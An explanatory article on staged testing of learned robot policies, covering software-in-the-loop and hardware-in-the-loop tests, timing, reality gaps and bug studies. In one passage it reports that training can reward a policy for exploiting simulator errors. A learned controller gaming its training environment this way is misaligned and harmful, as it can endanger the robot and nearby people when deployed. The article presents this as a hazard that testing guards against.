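# Hardware-in-the-loop and staged physical testing of robots between simulation and deployment

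## Why are there steps between simulation and work near people?

In staged testing, a robot goes through a series of trials between computer simulation and ordinary work. Each trial is closer to real conditions than the last, and each limits the harm the robot can do. Engineers test drones, driverless cars and walking robots this way.

Staged testing matters most for robots that run on a learned policy. A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to robot actions and that developers train rather than write by hand. Much of the training happens in simulation, where one computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and falls cause no damage. After training and before the robot starts a job near people, developers may run software-in-the-loop (SIL) tests, in which the robot's software controls a simulated robot, and hardware-in-the-loop (HIL)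 tests, which add some of the robot's real hardware. They then test the complete robot, typically on a tether, then behind a fence, then at reduced speed among people.

### What is unknown on the first day

A two-legged robot might carry totes, the plastic bins used in warehouses, from shelves to a conveyor. Its policy has done the job thousands of times in simulation and hardly ever falls. When an engineer switches on the first real machine, the team knows how the policy performs with the simulated motors, floor and workers, but not how far the real ones differ.

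Simulation differs from the real world in many ways at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what simulators leave out. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque (turning force) instantly, whereas a real motor lags and has slack in its gears. Few include the battery, although a drop in voltage lowers the available torque, so a robot with a low battery may be too weak for the quick step that kept it upright in simulation. Simulated people are simple figures that follow preset patterns. Developers also often give the real robot safety measures that they leave out of the simulator, such as virtual walls or a routine that slows the robot to a halt when messages stop arriving, and these can widen the gap.

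Motors and contact caused the most problems during development of *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoid robots. Some early policies also produced motions too aggressive for real motors to follow.

Altering one joint can be enough to spoil a working policy. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk in simulation, then tied a spring across one rear leg of the real robot. In four-second walks at a constant commanded speed, the robot drifted by more than 2 metres, and it failed outright when told to walk sideways in one direction. The researchers then recorded 64 short runs on the hardware, totalling a little over four minutes, and used them to correct the simulator's model of that joint. After retraining, the worst drift was about 0.4 metres. The correction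 took little data, but the data had to come from a real robot that was already walking badly. Unlike the warehouse team, Dao and Fern also knew which joint to correct, because they had tied the spring there themselves.

### Reality gap, hazard and risk

The reality gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues give it a mathematical form. For the physics of the robot and its surroundings, they write

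$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

Here $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. A second term of the same form compares simulated with real sensor readings. The average runs over the states and actions that occur in reality, so nobody can calculate the gap for a new robot until it has moved.

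Developers usually care about the performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. This gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. It can also be large because training rewarded the policy for exploiting errors in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy to hardware can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

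The measured gap between success in simulation and on hardware varies from one policy to the next. *HuGo* (2026) describes testing programs written by a language model to direct a lower-level controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid. For each task, the researchers ran the three programs with the highest success in simulation 15 times each on the robot. The best program succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on another, close to the simulated rates, but some of the others succeeded less often than in simulation because of contact and tracking errors. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but all of these programs had ranked at the top in simulation, and the differences between them became clear only on hardware.

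A high success rate may also hold only under a narrow range of conditions. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) examines a driving policy with a reported success rate of 90.11% on the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round and drives off forwards. When the researchers varied conditions that training had kept fixed, such as the weather and how settled the car was at the start, the policy completed the turn in 18.7% of 1,152 trials. The failed attempts were more aggressive than the successful ones.

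These percentages don't measure danger, which engineers describe with terms from machinery safety. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a robot that can topple or an elbow joint that can pinch a hand. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A robot that completes 999 deliveries in a busy aisle and falls on a worker during the next poses an unacceptable risk despite its excellent success rate. If a robot drops every tenth tote in an empty room, its success rate is poor, but it poses almost no risk to people.

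Residual risk is the risk that remains after the protective measures and tests so far. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes it a formal part of describing any test set-up. In one example, a warehouse robot's real gripper handles a contained load while a computer simulates the warehouse. Contact with people and untried combinations of delays remain listed as residual risks, whatever the test shows about the gripper.

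### Why nobody can read the answer in the code

With a hand-written controller, an engineer can settle some questions by analysis. Dao and Fern's robot has such a controller at its lowest level. A thousand times a second, it computes the torque for each joint as

$$\tau = K_p(\pi(o) - q) - K_d\,\dot{q},$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle and $\dot{q}$ its speed. The two constants set how stiff and how damped the joint is. From them and the load, an engineer can work out whether the joint will settle or oscillate.

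The target angle $\pi(o)$ is harder to check because it comes from the neural network, which turns sensor readings $o$ into new targets 50 times a second. The network's code is a short program of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights set during training, and a single weight seldom has a meaning that a reviewer could check. No line of code specifies what the robot should do when a foot slips. Singh and colleagues note that learned models inside control loops are difficult to verify with methods built for controllers that have an explicit mathematical description. Mathematicians can prove limits on the outputs of some networks, but a proof that the robot moves safely would also need an accurate model of the floor, the load and the people, which the team lacks.

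Developers therefore have to run the policy and watch it, which is a slow way to learn about rare failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows that after 20 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%. A robot that fails 14% of the time has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of passing 20 trials in a row. The first trials on real hardware thus take place while the failure rate is largely unknown, but the team can control how serious the consequences of a failure are.

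### Two ideas that order the steps

Each step replaces something simulated with the real thing, roughly in the order software, computer, motors, body, site, people. If a policy passed the previous step but fails this one, engineers can start by checking the newly real part and its connections.

The second idea is restriction. A team can limit the robot's energy, such as by capping its speed or the height of a possible fall. It can limit the robot's reach with a line or a fence, and limit exposure by keeping people away or letting in only a few. It can also limit the robot's authority, meaning the commands the robot may carry out without human approval. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) combines the two ideas in the rule that testing should raise realism, exposure and physical consequence gradually.

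The restrictions on a test have to change as real parts replace simulated ones, because the same fault becomes more dangerous. Singh and colleagues give the example of a late software message, which spoils the state of a simulated robot in a software-in-the-loop (SIL) test but can reach a powered motor in a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test. They therefore want teams to test the stop mechanism before moving from SIL to HIL. The stop command needs its own path, independent of the learned controller, because it would also be delayed if it waited in the same blocked queue as the late message.

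| Step | What is real | What is simulated | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The policy | Everything else | No physical motion |
| Software-in-the-loop | The software that will run on the robot | Robot hardware, site, people | No physical motion; limited network access |
| Processor-in-the-loop, the narrowest HIL test | Software and the robot's processor | Motors, body, site, people | No powered motion |
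| HIL with motors or other parts | Software, processor and some parts on a bench | Rest of the body, site, people | Energy and reach, through mounts, guards and a power cut-off |
| Mixed-reality test | The whole robot in a real space | Obstacles or people inserted into its sensor data | Exposure: real people stay clear |
| Tethered trial | The whole robot on a real floor | Usually nothing | Falls or travel, through a harness, gantry or line |
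| Caged trial | The whole robot with real loads | Usually nothing | Exposure: a fence keeps people out of reach |
| Reduced-speed pilot | Robot, workplace and people | Nothing | Speed, force, task or area |
| Full deployment | Robot, workplace and people | Nothing | Only what the permanent safety functions limit |

After each row there is a gate, where the firm uses set criteria to decide whether to advance, repeat the step or go back. The order of the rows is idealised, and teams may skip or combine steps. An arm bolted to a bench needs no harness because it cannot fall, and a team may well use a tether inside a cage.

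### Where the sequence comes from, and how developers depart from it

The in-the-loop steps come from aerospace and automotive control. Engineers in those fields had to test small computers, such as the controllers of jet engines and anti-lock brakes, when testing them in a real engine or car was expensive, dangerous or not yet possible. They connected the real controller to a simulator that generated the sensors' electrical signals and received the controller's commands. For anti-lock brakes, the simulator models the car's motion, the hydraulics and the road surface. Engineers could then provoke failures that would be dangerous on a real road, and could start testing before a prototype existed.

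This method is harder to apply to robots with learned policies. A brake controller deals with a few well-understood physical processes, while the tote-carrying robot also has to cope with loose objects and people, which are much harder to simulate.

Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, adapt the sequence to aircraft and merge some of its steps. Their first stage combines simulation and SIL. The second is HIL, with real flight controllers and onboard computers in a simulated environment. The third covers tests with nets, tethers and indoor arenas, and the last is flight in the open. They also report that many commercial drone developers go straight to real flights because they lack time, money or equipment. They consider this wasteful and hazardous, since developers then discover early bugs in flight.

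Other developers add or move steps. *E2E-Fly* (2026) takes a drone policy trained in one simulator and runs it unchanged in a second, to catch behaviour that depends on the peculiarities of the first. It also uses HIL tests before real flight. *Booster Lab* (2026) measures how the torque of a humanoid's real motors changes with speed and puts the resulting limits into the simulator before training begins.

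Many projects run in a loop. In the general recipe that Aljalbout and colleagues give, developers finish with trials in the real environment, then adjust the simulator and train again. This makes good use of scarce robot time, but it complicates testing. *Physical AI* points out that a team cannot use the same runs to fit a simulator and to show that the fit is accurate, or the same trials to choose a policy and to certify it. A team that keeps feeding hardware results back into training therefore needs fresh trials for the final evaluation.

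### What kind of evidence each step gives

Two surveys from 2026 describe what a developer can conclude from each stage of testing. Singh and colleagues distinguish six stages by the assumption each one drops. A benchmark on recorded data gives error rates but leaves out feedback, because the policy's actions don't affect the data. Simulation adds feedback but also introduces the simulator's errors. Software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing exposes faults in how the deployed software fits together, and hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing measures timing and responses to faults in real devices. A supervised field trial records incidents and human interventions under real conditions. Monitoring after release drops the assumption that those conditions stay the same.

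Later stages do not make the earlier ones redundant. Engineers cannot reconstruct a timing bug from a field trial if the software never logged it, nor can they learn from simulation alone how fast a physical relay opens. Singh and colleagues derive a weakest-link rule from this, under which a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. For the tote-carrying robot, even excellent data on grip would not make up for missing data on delays.

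*Physical AI* makes a similar argument with the example of a robot that moves a laboratory vial from one rack to another. In SIL, the developer can feed the software an outdated position or a duplicated request. HIL can reveal that the processor falls behind when several programs compete for it. Only a physical trial can test a slipping grip or a stop with a load in the hand. The monograph concludes that passing one stage does not establish the claims tested at another. It bases this on an engineering argument about what each apparatus contains, not on accident statistics.

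The two works define HIL slightly differently. In the vial example, the robot's own electronics are connected to a simulated machine, and even the sensor and motor signals may be artificial. Singh and colleagues describe an HIL stand in which a real gripper closes on a real load. "Passed HIL" can therefore mean that a processor kept up with a simulation or that a powered mechanism stopped in time. For this reason, *Physical AI* says every test report should identify which physical interfaces the test exercised.

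## What can software-in-the-loop testing find, and what does it miss?

A software-in-the-loop (SIL) test runs the program that will later command the real motors, so engineers can find many of the program's faults before the robot moves. But the program runs on an ordinary computer, without the robot's processor, sensors or motors, and all its sensor data comes from a simulator that has its own errors.

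### One cycle of the test

The warehouse robot's policy might issue a new command 50 times a second, so each test cycle covers 20 milliseconds of simulated time. The simulator calculates what the sensors would measure, such as the joint angles and the tilt of the body, and sends these readings to the control software. The software filters and scales them, puts them in the network's input order and runs the network. It turns the output into target angles, checks them against the joints' limits and sends them back. The simulator works out the resulting forces and simulates the robot's motion over the next 20 milliseconds, usually in smaller steps. *Booster Lab* uses four physics steps of 5 milliseconds for each command. The simulator then calculates the next readings from the robot's new position.

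NVIDIA's *Digital Twin Robotics*, a practical exercise for developers, runs a walking humanoid through this cycle in a simulated warehouse. The simulator sends sensor data through ROS (Robot Operating System), a common framework for passing messages between robot programs. Other ROS programs run the network and return its actions, and a person steers the robot from a keyboard.

Many policies also keep a memory of recent readings, which the test has to clear before each trial. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a system that connects policies to simulators and robots, therefore begins every trial with an explicit reset. If a message is lost and the program repeats the request after a timeout, the policy may process the same reading twice, leaving its memory out of step with what the robot did.

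Engineers can run the simulated clock in two ways. In stepped time, the simulator stops after each step and waits for the next command, however long the software takes. This makes trials easier to repeat exactly and lets them run faster than real time if the computer is quick enough. In real time, the simulated robot keeps moving while the software computes, so a late command may arrive after the robot has begun to tip. Only real-time trials reveal such delays, and they reveal only some of them. Delays on a desktop computer are also a poor guide to delays on the robot's own computer, so engineers have to measure the robot's delays with hardware in the loop.

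SIL tests are most useful when they run after every code change, so speed matters. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) describes how the automated tests of ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, run the simulated clock at ten times normal speed.

### How SIL differs from training

Developers also train the policy in a simulator, but training leaves out most of the software that the robot will use. A training program typically copies numbers straight from the simulator's memory into the network, with no messages to decode and no fallback routines. After training, developers export the network to a file and load it into another program, which has to rebuild the network's inputs from messages in the robot's real formats.

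Mistakes in this step are easy to make and hard to see because the network receives an unlabelled list of numbers. If the training program listed all the left leg's joints first but the robot's software alternates between left and right, every number is valid but most are in the wrong place, and the robot falls over without any error message appearing. Supplying an angle in degrees when the network was trained on radians has a similar effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists misordered inputs as a typical fault after programmers reorganise their code, alongside outdated readings and wrong scaling. It recommends automatic checks on the layout of the inputs and a log of each reading's age.

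Some tools make such checks before anything runs. *Nautilus* (2026), a system for connecting policies to test environments and robots, compares the policy's specification with that of the environment or robot, including the names and data types of the inputs, the number of outputs and the type of command. This comparison cannot catch a joint that has the right name but turns in the opposite direction, though a SIL run can, provided the simulated joint turns the same way as the real one.

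The SIL test has to use the robot's own conversion code, or it checks a different program from the one the robot runs. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a collection of simulated robots and training tasks, has a companion tool that runs the same observation and control code in a simulated check and on the real robot. In *ZEST* (2026), a method for teaching robots athletic movements, the exported policy includes a record of its settings. The same process uses this record to configure the test simulator and later the robot, so nobody has to copy values by hand.

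However, the record of a policy's settings can itself be wrong. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance. The exported file contained the network and the settings that the robot would apply, including each joint's stiffness and damping. Some policies that had performed excellently in simulation made the real robot tremble, veer off and fall, without any error message. Shehata traced the problem to the export. Training varies the robot's physical parameters at random so that the policy learns to tolerate differences, and this process had corrupted the settings in the file, although the network was correct.

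Shehata added an automatic check that detects the corruption from the file alone, and also replays each exported policy in simulation through the program that runs on the robot. A replay can expose wrong joint settings only if the simulated motors use the settings in the exported file. If the simulator keeps its own correct copy, the simulated robot will dance well even though the real one falls.

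### Causing faults on purpose

SIL allows fault injection, in which the test cuts off a sensor, freezes an image or delays a message at a chosen moment. This is a good way to test fallback logic, the code that takes over when readings are missing or implausible.

*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, 2021) describes several bugs that such tests can reveal in ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot. In one, a failed GPS reported a speed of zero, and the software treated this as a stall and switched off the motors in mid-flight. Another bug appeared only when two faults occurred in sequence. The drone lost GPS and started its fallback routine, then the battery ran low and triggered a second routine that needed GPS to fly home. The second routine cancelled the first and then failed, so the drone hovered until the battery was empty.

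Each test also needs a rule for deciding whether the software behaved correctly. Taylor and colleagues required that the drone not hit anything and that it either follow the pilot's commands or carry out a fallback routine. They put five old bugs back into the autopilots and triggered them in SIL. Two of the five also appeared when a sensor that the original bug report had not mentioned failed. Some symptoms took 10 seconds or more to develop, so a test that ended soon after the fault would have missed them.

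### A second physics engine

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates motion and contact. Each engine makes its own approximations, especially when a foot meets the floor, so some developers repeat their tests in a second engine, as *E2E-Fly* does for drones. *Booster Lab* first replays its policies in MuJoCo, an engine not used in training. This mainly tests the physics. It then runs the exported policy in a third simulator, Webots, with the robot model and software interface used in deployment, so this run also tests the interface.

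Differences between engines can come from a single default value. The rotor inside a joint's motor is light, but it spins faster than the joint by the gear ratio $N$. The joint therefore behaves as if it had extra inertia

$$J_{\text{arm}} = N^2 J_m,$$

where $J_m$ is the inertia of the rotor alone. At a gear ratio of 10, the rotor counts a hundredfold. *SKooP* (2026), a training method for legged robots, used the simulator Isaac Gym, which sets this extra inertia to zero by default. A value of zero caused failure in MuJoCo. With a small positive value there, the robot completed its trials, but it followed commands to turn less accurately.

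Other policies transfer without trouble. *UniLab* (2026) describes a robot training system and tests policies by swapping them between two engines in both directions, with 100 episodes for each combination. Policies for walking, dancing and flipping off a wall succeeded every time in both engines. Only the policies for a back-and-forth shuttle run became noticeably less reliable.

If a policy fails in the second engine, developers know that it depends on something the two engines treat differently, but not which engine is closer to reality. Engines also share many simplifications, such as a perfectly rigid floor, so a policy can succeed in both and still fail on the robot. The second simulator is more informative if someone has compared it with the robot. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), the researchers trained in Isaac Lab but validated in a MuJoCo model that they had checked against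 hardware. That model also included the robot's closed linkages, in which several rods form a loop.

### What studies of autopilot bugs found

To find out how many real faults a SIL test could have caught, Timperley and colleagues identified 228 fixed bugs in ArduPilot's history and judged what it would take to trigger each one. Most would not be difficult to reproduce in simulation, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Only 10 bugs needed physical hardware, and 4 of those affected only lights and sounds. Concurrent events were needed to trigger 13 bugs, and 22 needed particular surroundings, such as wind. Configuration was a more common obstacle, since 81 bugs appeared only with certain settings.

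Many of the bugs were simple. In one, a missing line of code meant that a command to release the parachute also started a motor test. In another, telling a drone to switch on its motors when they were already on made it impossible to switch them on again later. A few commands in a simulated field can trigger either bug.

These 2018 results were good evidence for SIL, but the sample of bugs was biased in its favour. The researchers took bugs from the code specific to each type of vehicle and left out ArduPilot's shared libraries, which contain the sensor drivers (the programs that communicate with the sensors). SIL usually replaces both a sensor and its driver with a simulated sensor, so the test never runs the real driver.

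Taylor and colleagues included this code in their study of 277 bugs from ArduPilot and PX4. Of the 63 bugs they attributed to mishandled sensors, 23 could make a drone crash or fly out of control, compared with 24 of the 183 bugs caused by incorrect program logic. A sensor bug was thus almost three times as likely to be dangerous as a logic bug. Simulation could still reproduce many of the sensor bugs, because 25 of them appeared when a sensor failed, and most of those could appear at any time in any flight mode. But 17 sensor bugs were in drivers and appeared only on specific hardware.

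In the later study, 74% of the bugs appeared under default settings, without special hardware or timing. Both studies therefore indicate that SIL can reproduce most known autopilot bugs, though neither includes bugs that nobody had found or fixed.

### Why the results may not carry over to learned policies

Autopilot bugs are usually confined to a small part of the code. For 183 of the 228 ArduPilot bugs, developers edited only one file, and half of the fixes added no more than five lines. If a learned policy stumbles when carrying a heavy tote, developers have no faulty line to correct. They have to retrain the policy, which can change its behaviour in situations where it used to work.

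A correct response is also harder to define for a walking robot. A test of a command to switch on the motors only has to check whether they are on, but a robot that walks around a worker can take many acceptable paths. Engineers have to choose limits for its distance, speed and balance, and the test result depends on those choices. The surroundings also matter more, because a walking robot touches the floor at every step, while a drone in open air touches nothing. The walking robot's success depends on friction, load and motor strength together. Timperley and colleagues warned that systems more complex than ArduPilot may have bugs that are harder to reproduce.

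*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 885 bugs in 80 projects that use AI to control robots. About 74% affected functions that distinguish these robots, such as AI-based perception, grasping, learned control and detailed simulation, but only 118 bugs had a cause specific to AI robots. Most came from ordinary mistakes, and the most common was assigning a wrong value to a variable. SIL can therefore find many faults in the software around a learned policy.

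Of the 118 bugs with AI-specific causes, 79 had several causes for one symptom or several symptoms from one cause, which makes them difficult to trace. The simulation code also had more bugs than any other part of the projects studied. A fault in the simulator may therefore cause a strange fall in SIL, or a misleadingly good result.

### Testing outside the training conditions

SIL's main advantage for learned policies is the number of trials it allows. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* used many trials to examine the J-turn controller whose reported success rate is 90.11%. The controller is simpler than most learned policies. It produces a schedule of fixed commands for five phases, such as reversing and counter-steering, and the conditions for switching from one phase to the next.

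The researchers tested every combination of six variables in CARLA, a driving simulator. They varied the weather (four types), the waiting time before the start (four), the reversing speed at which steering began (four), the heading at which the car began to counter-steer (three), the time of day (day or night) and the length of recording after the manoeuvre (three). This gave $4 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 1{,}152$ trials. Time of day and recording length should have had no effect, and they had almost none, which suggests that they did not distort the test.

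To pass, the car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, and stop spinning and sliding before the controller handed back control. The car completed the turn in 215 trials but was still spinning or sliding at the end of 20 of them, leaving 195 accepted trials, or 16.9% of all trials.

This figure is an average over a grid that the researchers chose, and two of the variables were the controller's own switching points, which they deliberately moved. It therefore does not predict how often the controller would fail on a road. Half of the twelve combinations of switching points never passed, while those with a switching speed of 10 metres per second passed in 37.5% to 56.2% of trials. No trial passed if the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, most likely because the suspension was still settling.

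The choice of pass criterion changed the conclusion even more. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had finished. That score ranked one combination of switching points best, with 54.2% success. Under the stricter criterion, that combination never passed, because the car stopped turning too early and reached the required heading only by coasting.

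The researchers then used the results to choose conditions for a real Mini Cooper in an open car park. They reversed at about 6 metres per second, a speed at which the simulated car could complete the turn without nearing its physical limits. The real car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees in two runs and stayed under control. At this speed the simulated car had passed with only one of the three counter-steering points, and in only 43.8% of trials with that point, so the choice was safe largely because the speed was low. Two runs are too few to confirm a success rate. Comparison with the real runs also showed that the simulated sideways forces were greater than any tyre could produce, so the researchers could not use the simulation to set a limit on force.

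A full grid soon becomes too large as variables are added, so the researchers also tried a search that starts with extreme values and then concentrates on the boundary between passing and failing. It found 181 of the 195 accepted trials with 55% of the effort, but missed two small groups of safe conditions surrounded by failures.

### How much testing developers do

Few public projects test robot controllers systematically. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 141 open-source repositories containing 184 ROS-based robot controllers and found signs of testing in 90 of the repositories. Its standard was generous, since it counted files for starting a simulator as evidence of simulation testing.

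By that standard, 78 repositories used simulation, mostly so that a developer could judge the robot's behaviour by eye. Only one contained predefined scenarios, in which the robot follows a circle, a line and a figure of eight, and it had no automatic rule for deciding whether the robot had passed. Some projects tested individual functions, for example by checking that a setting loads correctly, but none tested how a controller's output changes over time.

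The study provides little evidence about learned policies because only one of the 184 controllers used reinforcement learning, the usual training method for walking robots. It also could not detect tests that left no public trace, and robot manufacturers may test far more thoroughly. It does show that a simulator in a project's files is poor evidence of SIL testing. A buyer or inspector would need to see the scenarios, the injected faults and the pass criteria.

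### Which risks SIL removes and which it leaves

A thorough SIL test greatly reduces the risk that a swapped joint, a wrong unit or a broken fallback routine will reach a powered robot. The protection covers only the software version and situations the team tested, and it disappears if the robot later runs conversion code that differs from the code used in the test.

Software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing can miss physical failures that its simulator doesn't reproduce. Shehata's first dance policy completed 98.3% of its ten-second episodes in the training simulator, but the real robot fell in every recorded trial. A later version scored slightly lower in simulation, at 97.6%, but danced on the real robot for 22 seconds without support. Shehata had trained it to cope with a position estimate that drifts steadily, as the real robot's does. The earlier simulation had only added random errors that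 averaged out to zero, and the worse policy would probably have scored higher in a SIL test with those same errors. All versions also fell on foam mats, because every simulated floor had been rigid.

SIL testing can add risk if a team relaxes the precautions for the first physical trial because of a high score. The score does not measure the behavior of the real sensor drivers, the strength of the motors under load, or the time the robot's processor needs for each command.

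## What does hardware-in-the-loop testing add?

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing replaces part of a simulated robot with the real part. If the robot's own computer controls a simulated body, engineers can measure how long each command takes. If they connect real motors or a real contact surface to a simulation of the rest, they can measure forces, friction and heat. The link between the real and simulated parts adds its own delays, which can distort the result.

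### The robot's computer with a simulated body

NVIDIA's developer tutorial *Hardware-in-the-Loop* sets up a walking humanoid for a processor-in-the-loop test, the narrowest form of HIL. The policy runs on a Jetson Orin, a small computer built for robots, while a second machine with a desktop graphics card simulates the robot's body. The two exchange sensor readings and commands as ROS messages over a network.

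Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the same test cycle as software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, but the simulation has to run in real time because otherwise a processor ten times too slow would still pass.

### Twenty milliseconds per cycle

A policy that runs 50 times a second (50 Hz) leaves the computer 20 milliseconds to collect the sensor readings, run the network and send the commands. Running the network may take only a small part of that time. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) describes a small humanoid whose onboard computer takes 3.2 milliseconds to run the network once.

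Collecting the readings can take longer. Asimov, an open-source humanoid made by the company Menlo, reads its motors one after another. According to Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026), the hip readings are already 6 to 9 milliseconds old by the time the ankle motors are read. If a robot had both of these delays and needed another 3 milliseconds to filter the readings and send the commands, it would use up to about 15 milliseconds of each cycle, leaving 5.

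That margin covers the average cycle but not necessarily the slowest ones. The robot completes 1,000 cycles in about 20 seconds, so if one inference in 1,000 overruns, it misses a deadline about every 20 seconds, or about 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift. The average inference time would barely change. If 999 inferences take 3.2 milliseconds and one takes 30, the average is 3.23 milliseconds. Engineers therefore need to record the slowest cycles as well as the average.

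They also need long tests. If overruns happened independently, a ten-second run would contain none about 61% of the time, and a one-minute run about 5% of the time. Real overruns tend to cluster, because whatever slows one cycle, such as another program writing a large file, often slows the next few too. A single missed deadline may do no harm, because the motors keep moving towards their previous targets until the next command arrives, but ten in a row leave a walking robot without a new command for a fifth of a second.

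A robot can also meet every deadline and still act on readings that are too old. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy controlled an arm at 10 Hz, which allows 100 milliseconds per cycle. Camera images took about 30 milliseconds to reach the computer, and processing and inference took about 5 each. With this total latency of about 40 milliseconds, the arm moved smoothly. When the researchers slowed inference to 60 milliseconds, the total rose to about 95 milliseconds, which still fitted into the cycle, but the arm became jittery and performed much worse.

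### What a late reading does to a learned policy

A robot tipping over at 1 radian per second leans a further 1.1 degrees in 20 milliseconds. If its readings arrive 20 milliseconds late, the policy corrects for the earlier lean. The correction is too weak while the robot is tipping and lasts too long once it starts to swing back. Training tunes the strength of the policy's corrections to the delays in the simulator, so if the delay on the robot is longer, a correction that worked in simulation can overshoot.

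Several experiments from 2026 measured how much extra delay a policy tolerates. *SONIC-K1* (2026) trained a small humanoid to imitate recorded human movements and tested it in simulation on 200 new recordings per condition. Reducing the motors to 70% of their strength or adding a 2-kilogram load hardly affected the policy, and at least 98% of trials ended without a fall. The policy also succeeded in 98.5% of trials with a 20-millisecond delay, but in only 56.0% with a 40-millisecond delay.

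The policy that performs best in simulation may tolerate delay the least. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two walking policies for a four-legged robot. One handled harder terrain in simulation but did worse on the real robot. Its gait was bouncier, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time. To test whether timing was the cause, the researchers delayed both policies' commands by 20 milliseconds in simulation. The bouncier policy's error in following speed commands rose from 0.17 to 0.47, and in one run on rough ground it tipped over after about five seconds. The error of the other policy, which always kept a foot on the ground, rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

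Networks with memory may work better when joint readings are delayed. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), a network with memory kept up its walking rhythm when readings arrived up to 320 milliseconds later than in training, while the leg movements commanded by a network without memory shrank. However, the commands did not affect the next readings, so the test doesn't show that the robot would have stayed upright.

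Unlike a walking robot, an arm can hold still until the next command is ready. *Homeward* (2026) tested both waiting and acting on old readings in simulation, with a delay of a quarter of a second. Acting on old camera images and joint readings reduced success rates by 15 to 48 percentage points, even for policies the researchers had not modified. These policies plan several movements at a time, and a plan based on an old position repeats movements the arm has already made. Many developers let the robot carry out one plan while the network computes the next, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jetson-PI*, note that this hides only part of the delay on small onboard computers.

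Most of these experiments used a fixed delay that the researchers chose, so they show how much delay a policy tolerates but not how much the robot's computer will cause. A processor-in-the-loop test measures the computer's delay, and engineers need both figures to judge whether the robot is ready to move.

### Compressed models on the robot's own chip

Some robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network with billions of weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To fit such a model on a small computer, developers often compress it by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed policy differs slightly from the one they trained, and it may not run faster.

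Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, ran the same 4-bit model files on three chips. Compression reduced memory use by a factor of two to three on all of them. On the L4, a small data-centre chip, the compressed models ran up to 14% faster than the 16-bit versions, but on the Jetson AGX Thor, which NVIDIA builds for robots, they ran up to 1.9 times slower. Using fewer bits helps when loading weights from memory takes most of the time. In one of the tested models, arithmetic instead limited the speed of the compressed layers, and expanding the weights before each calculation added more work. Those layers also took only 11 of the 131 milliseconds per inference on a large data-centre chip, so even reducing their time to zero would have made inference only 1.09 times faster.

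Other methods do gain speed. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026) reports that 4-bit models ran 1.20 to 1.33 times faster on a Jetson Orin. Its method reduces the network's intermediate results as well as its weights to 4 bits, and calculates directly with the 4-bit numbers. This fits the argument by Bukhari and colleagues that layers limited by arithmetic run faster only if both the weights and the intermediate results are in low precision. Developers can therefore infer little about latency from the label "4-bit" alone.

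A model can also run out of memory after it has loaded successfully. *EdgeVLN* (Jonna, Namgung and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that follows written navigation instructions, using a Jetson Orin NX board with 16 gigabytes of memory. The 8-bit version loaded normally but ran out of memory after eight steps. Three 4-bit versions succeeded almost as often in simulation as the original, but one took 0.67 seconds per step and another took more than 21 seconds. The researchers measured success on a different computer and measured timing by replaying 89 recorded images to the board while the robot stood still, so neither test shows how well the robot would navigate with those delays.

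Rare inputs are another reason to test the exact file in a closed loop, where each command affects the next image. Bukhari and colleagues found a single camera image that caused a number inside one compressed network to exceed the maximum for its 16-bit format. The program crashed, which on a real robot would have stopped the commands mid-movement. The crash could not have been predicted from the network's average error on recorded images, which was 3.6%.

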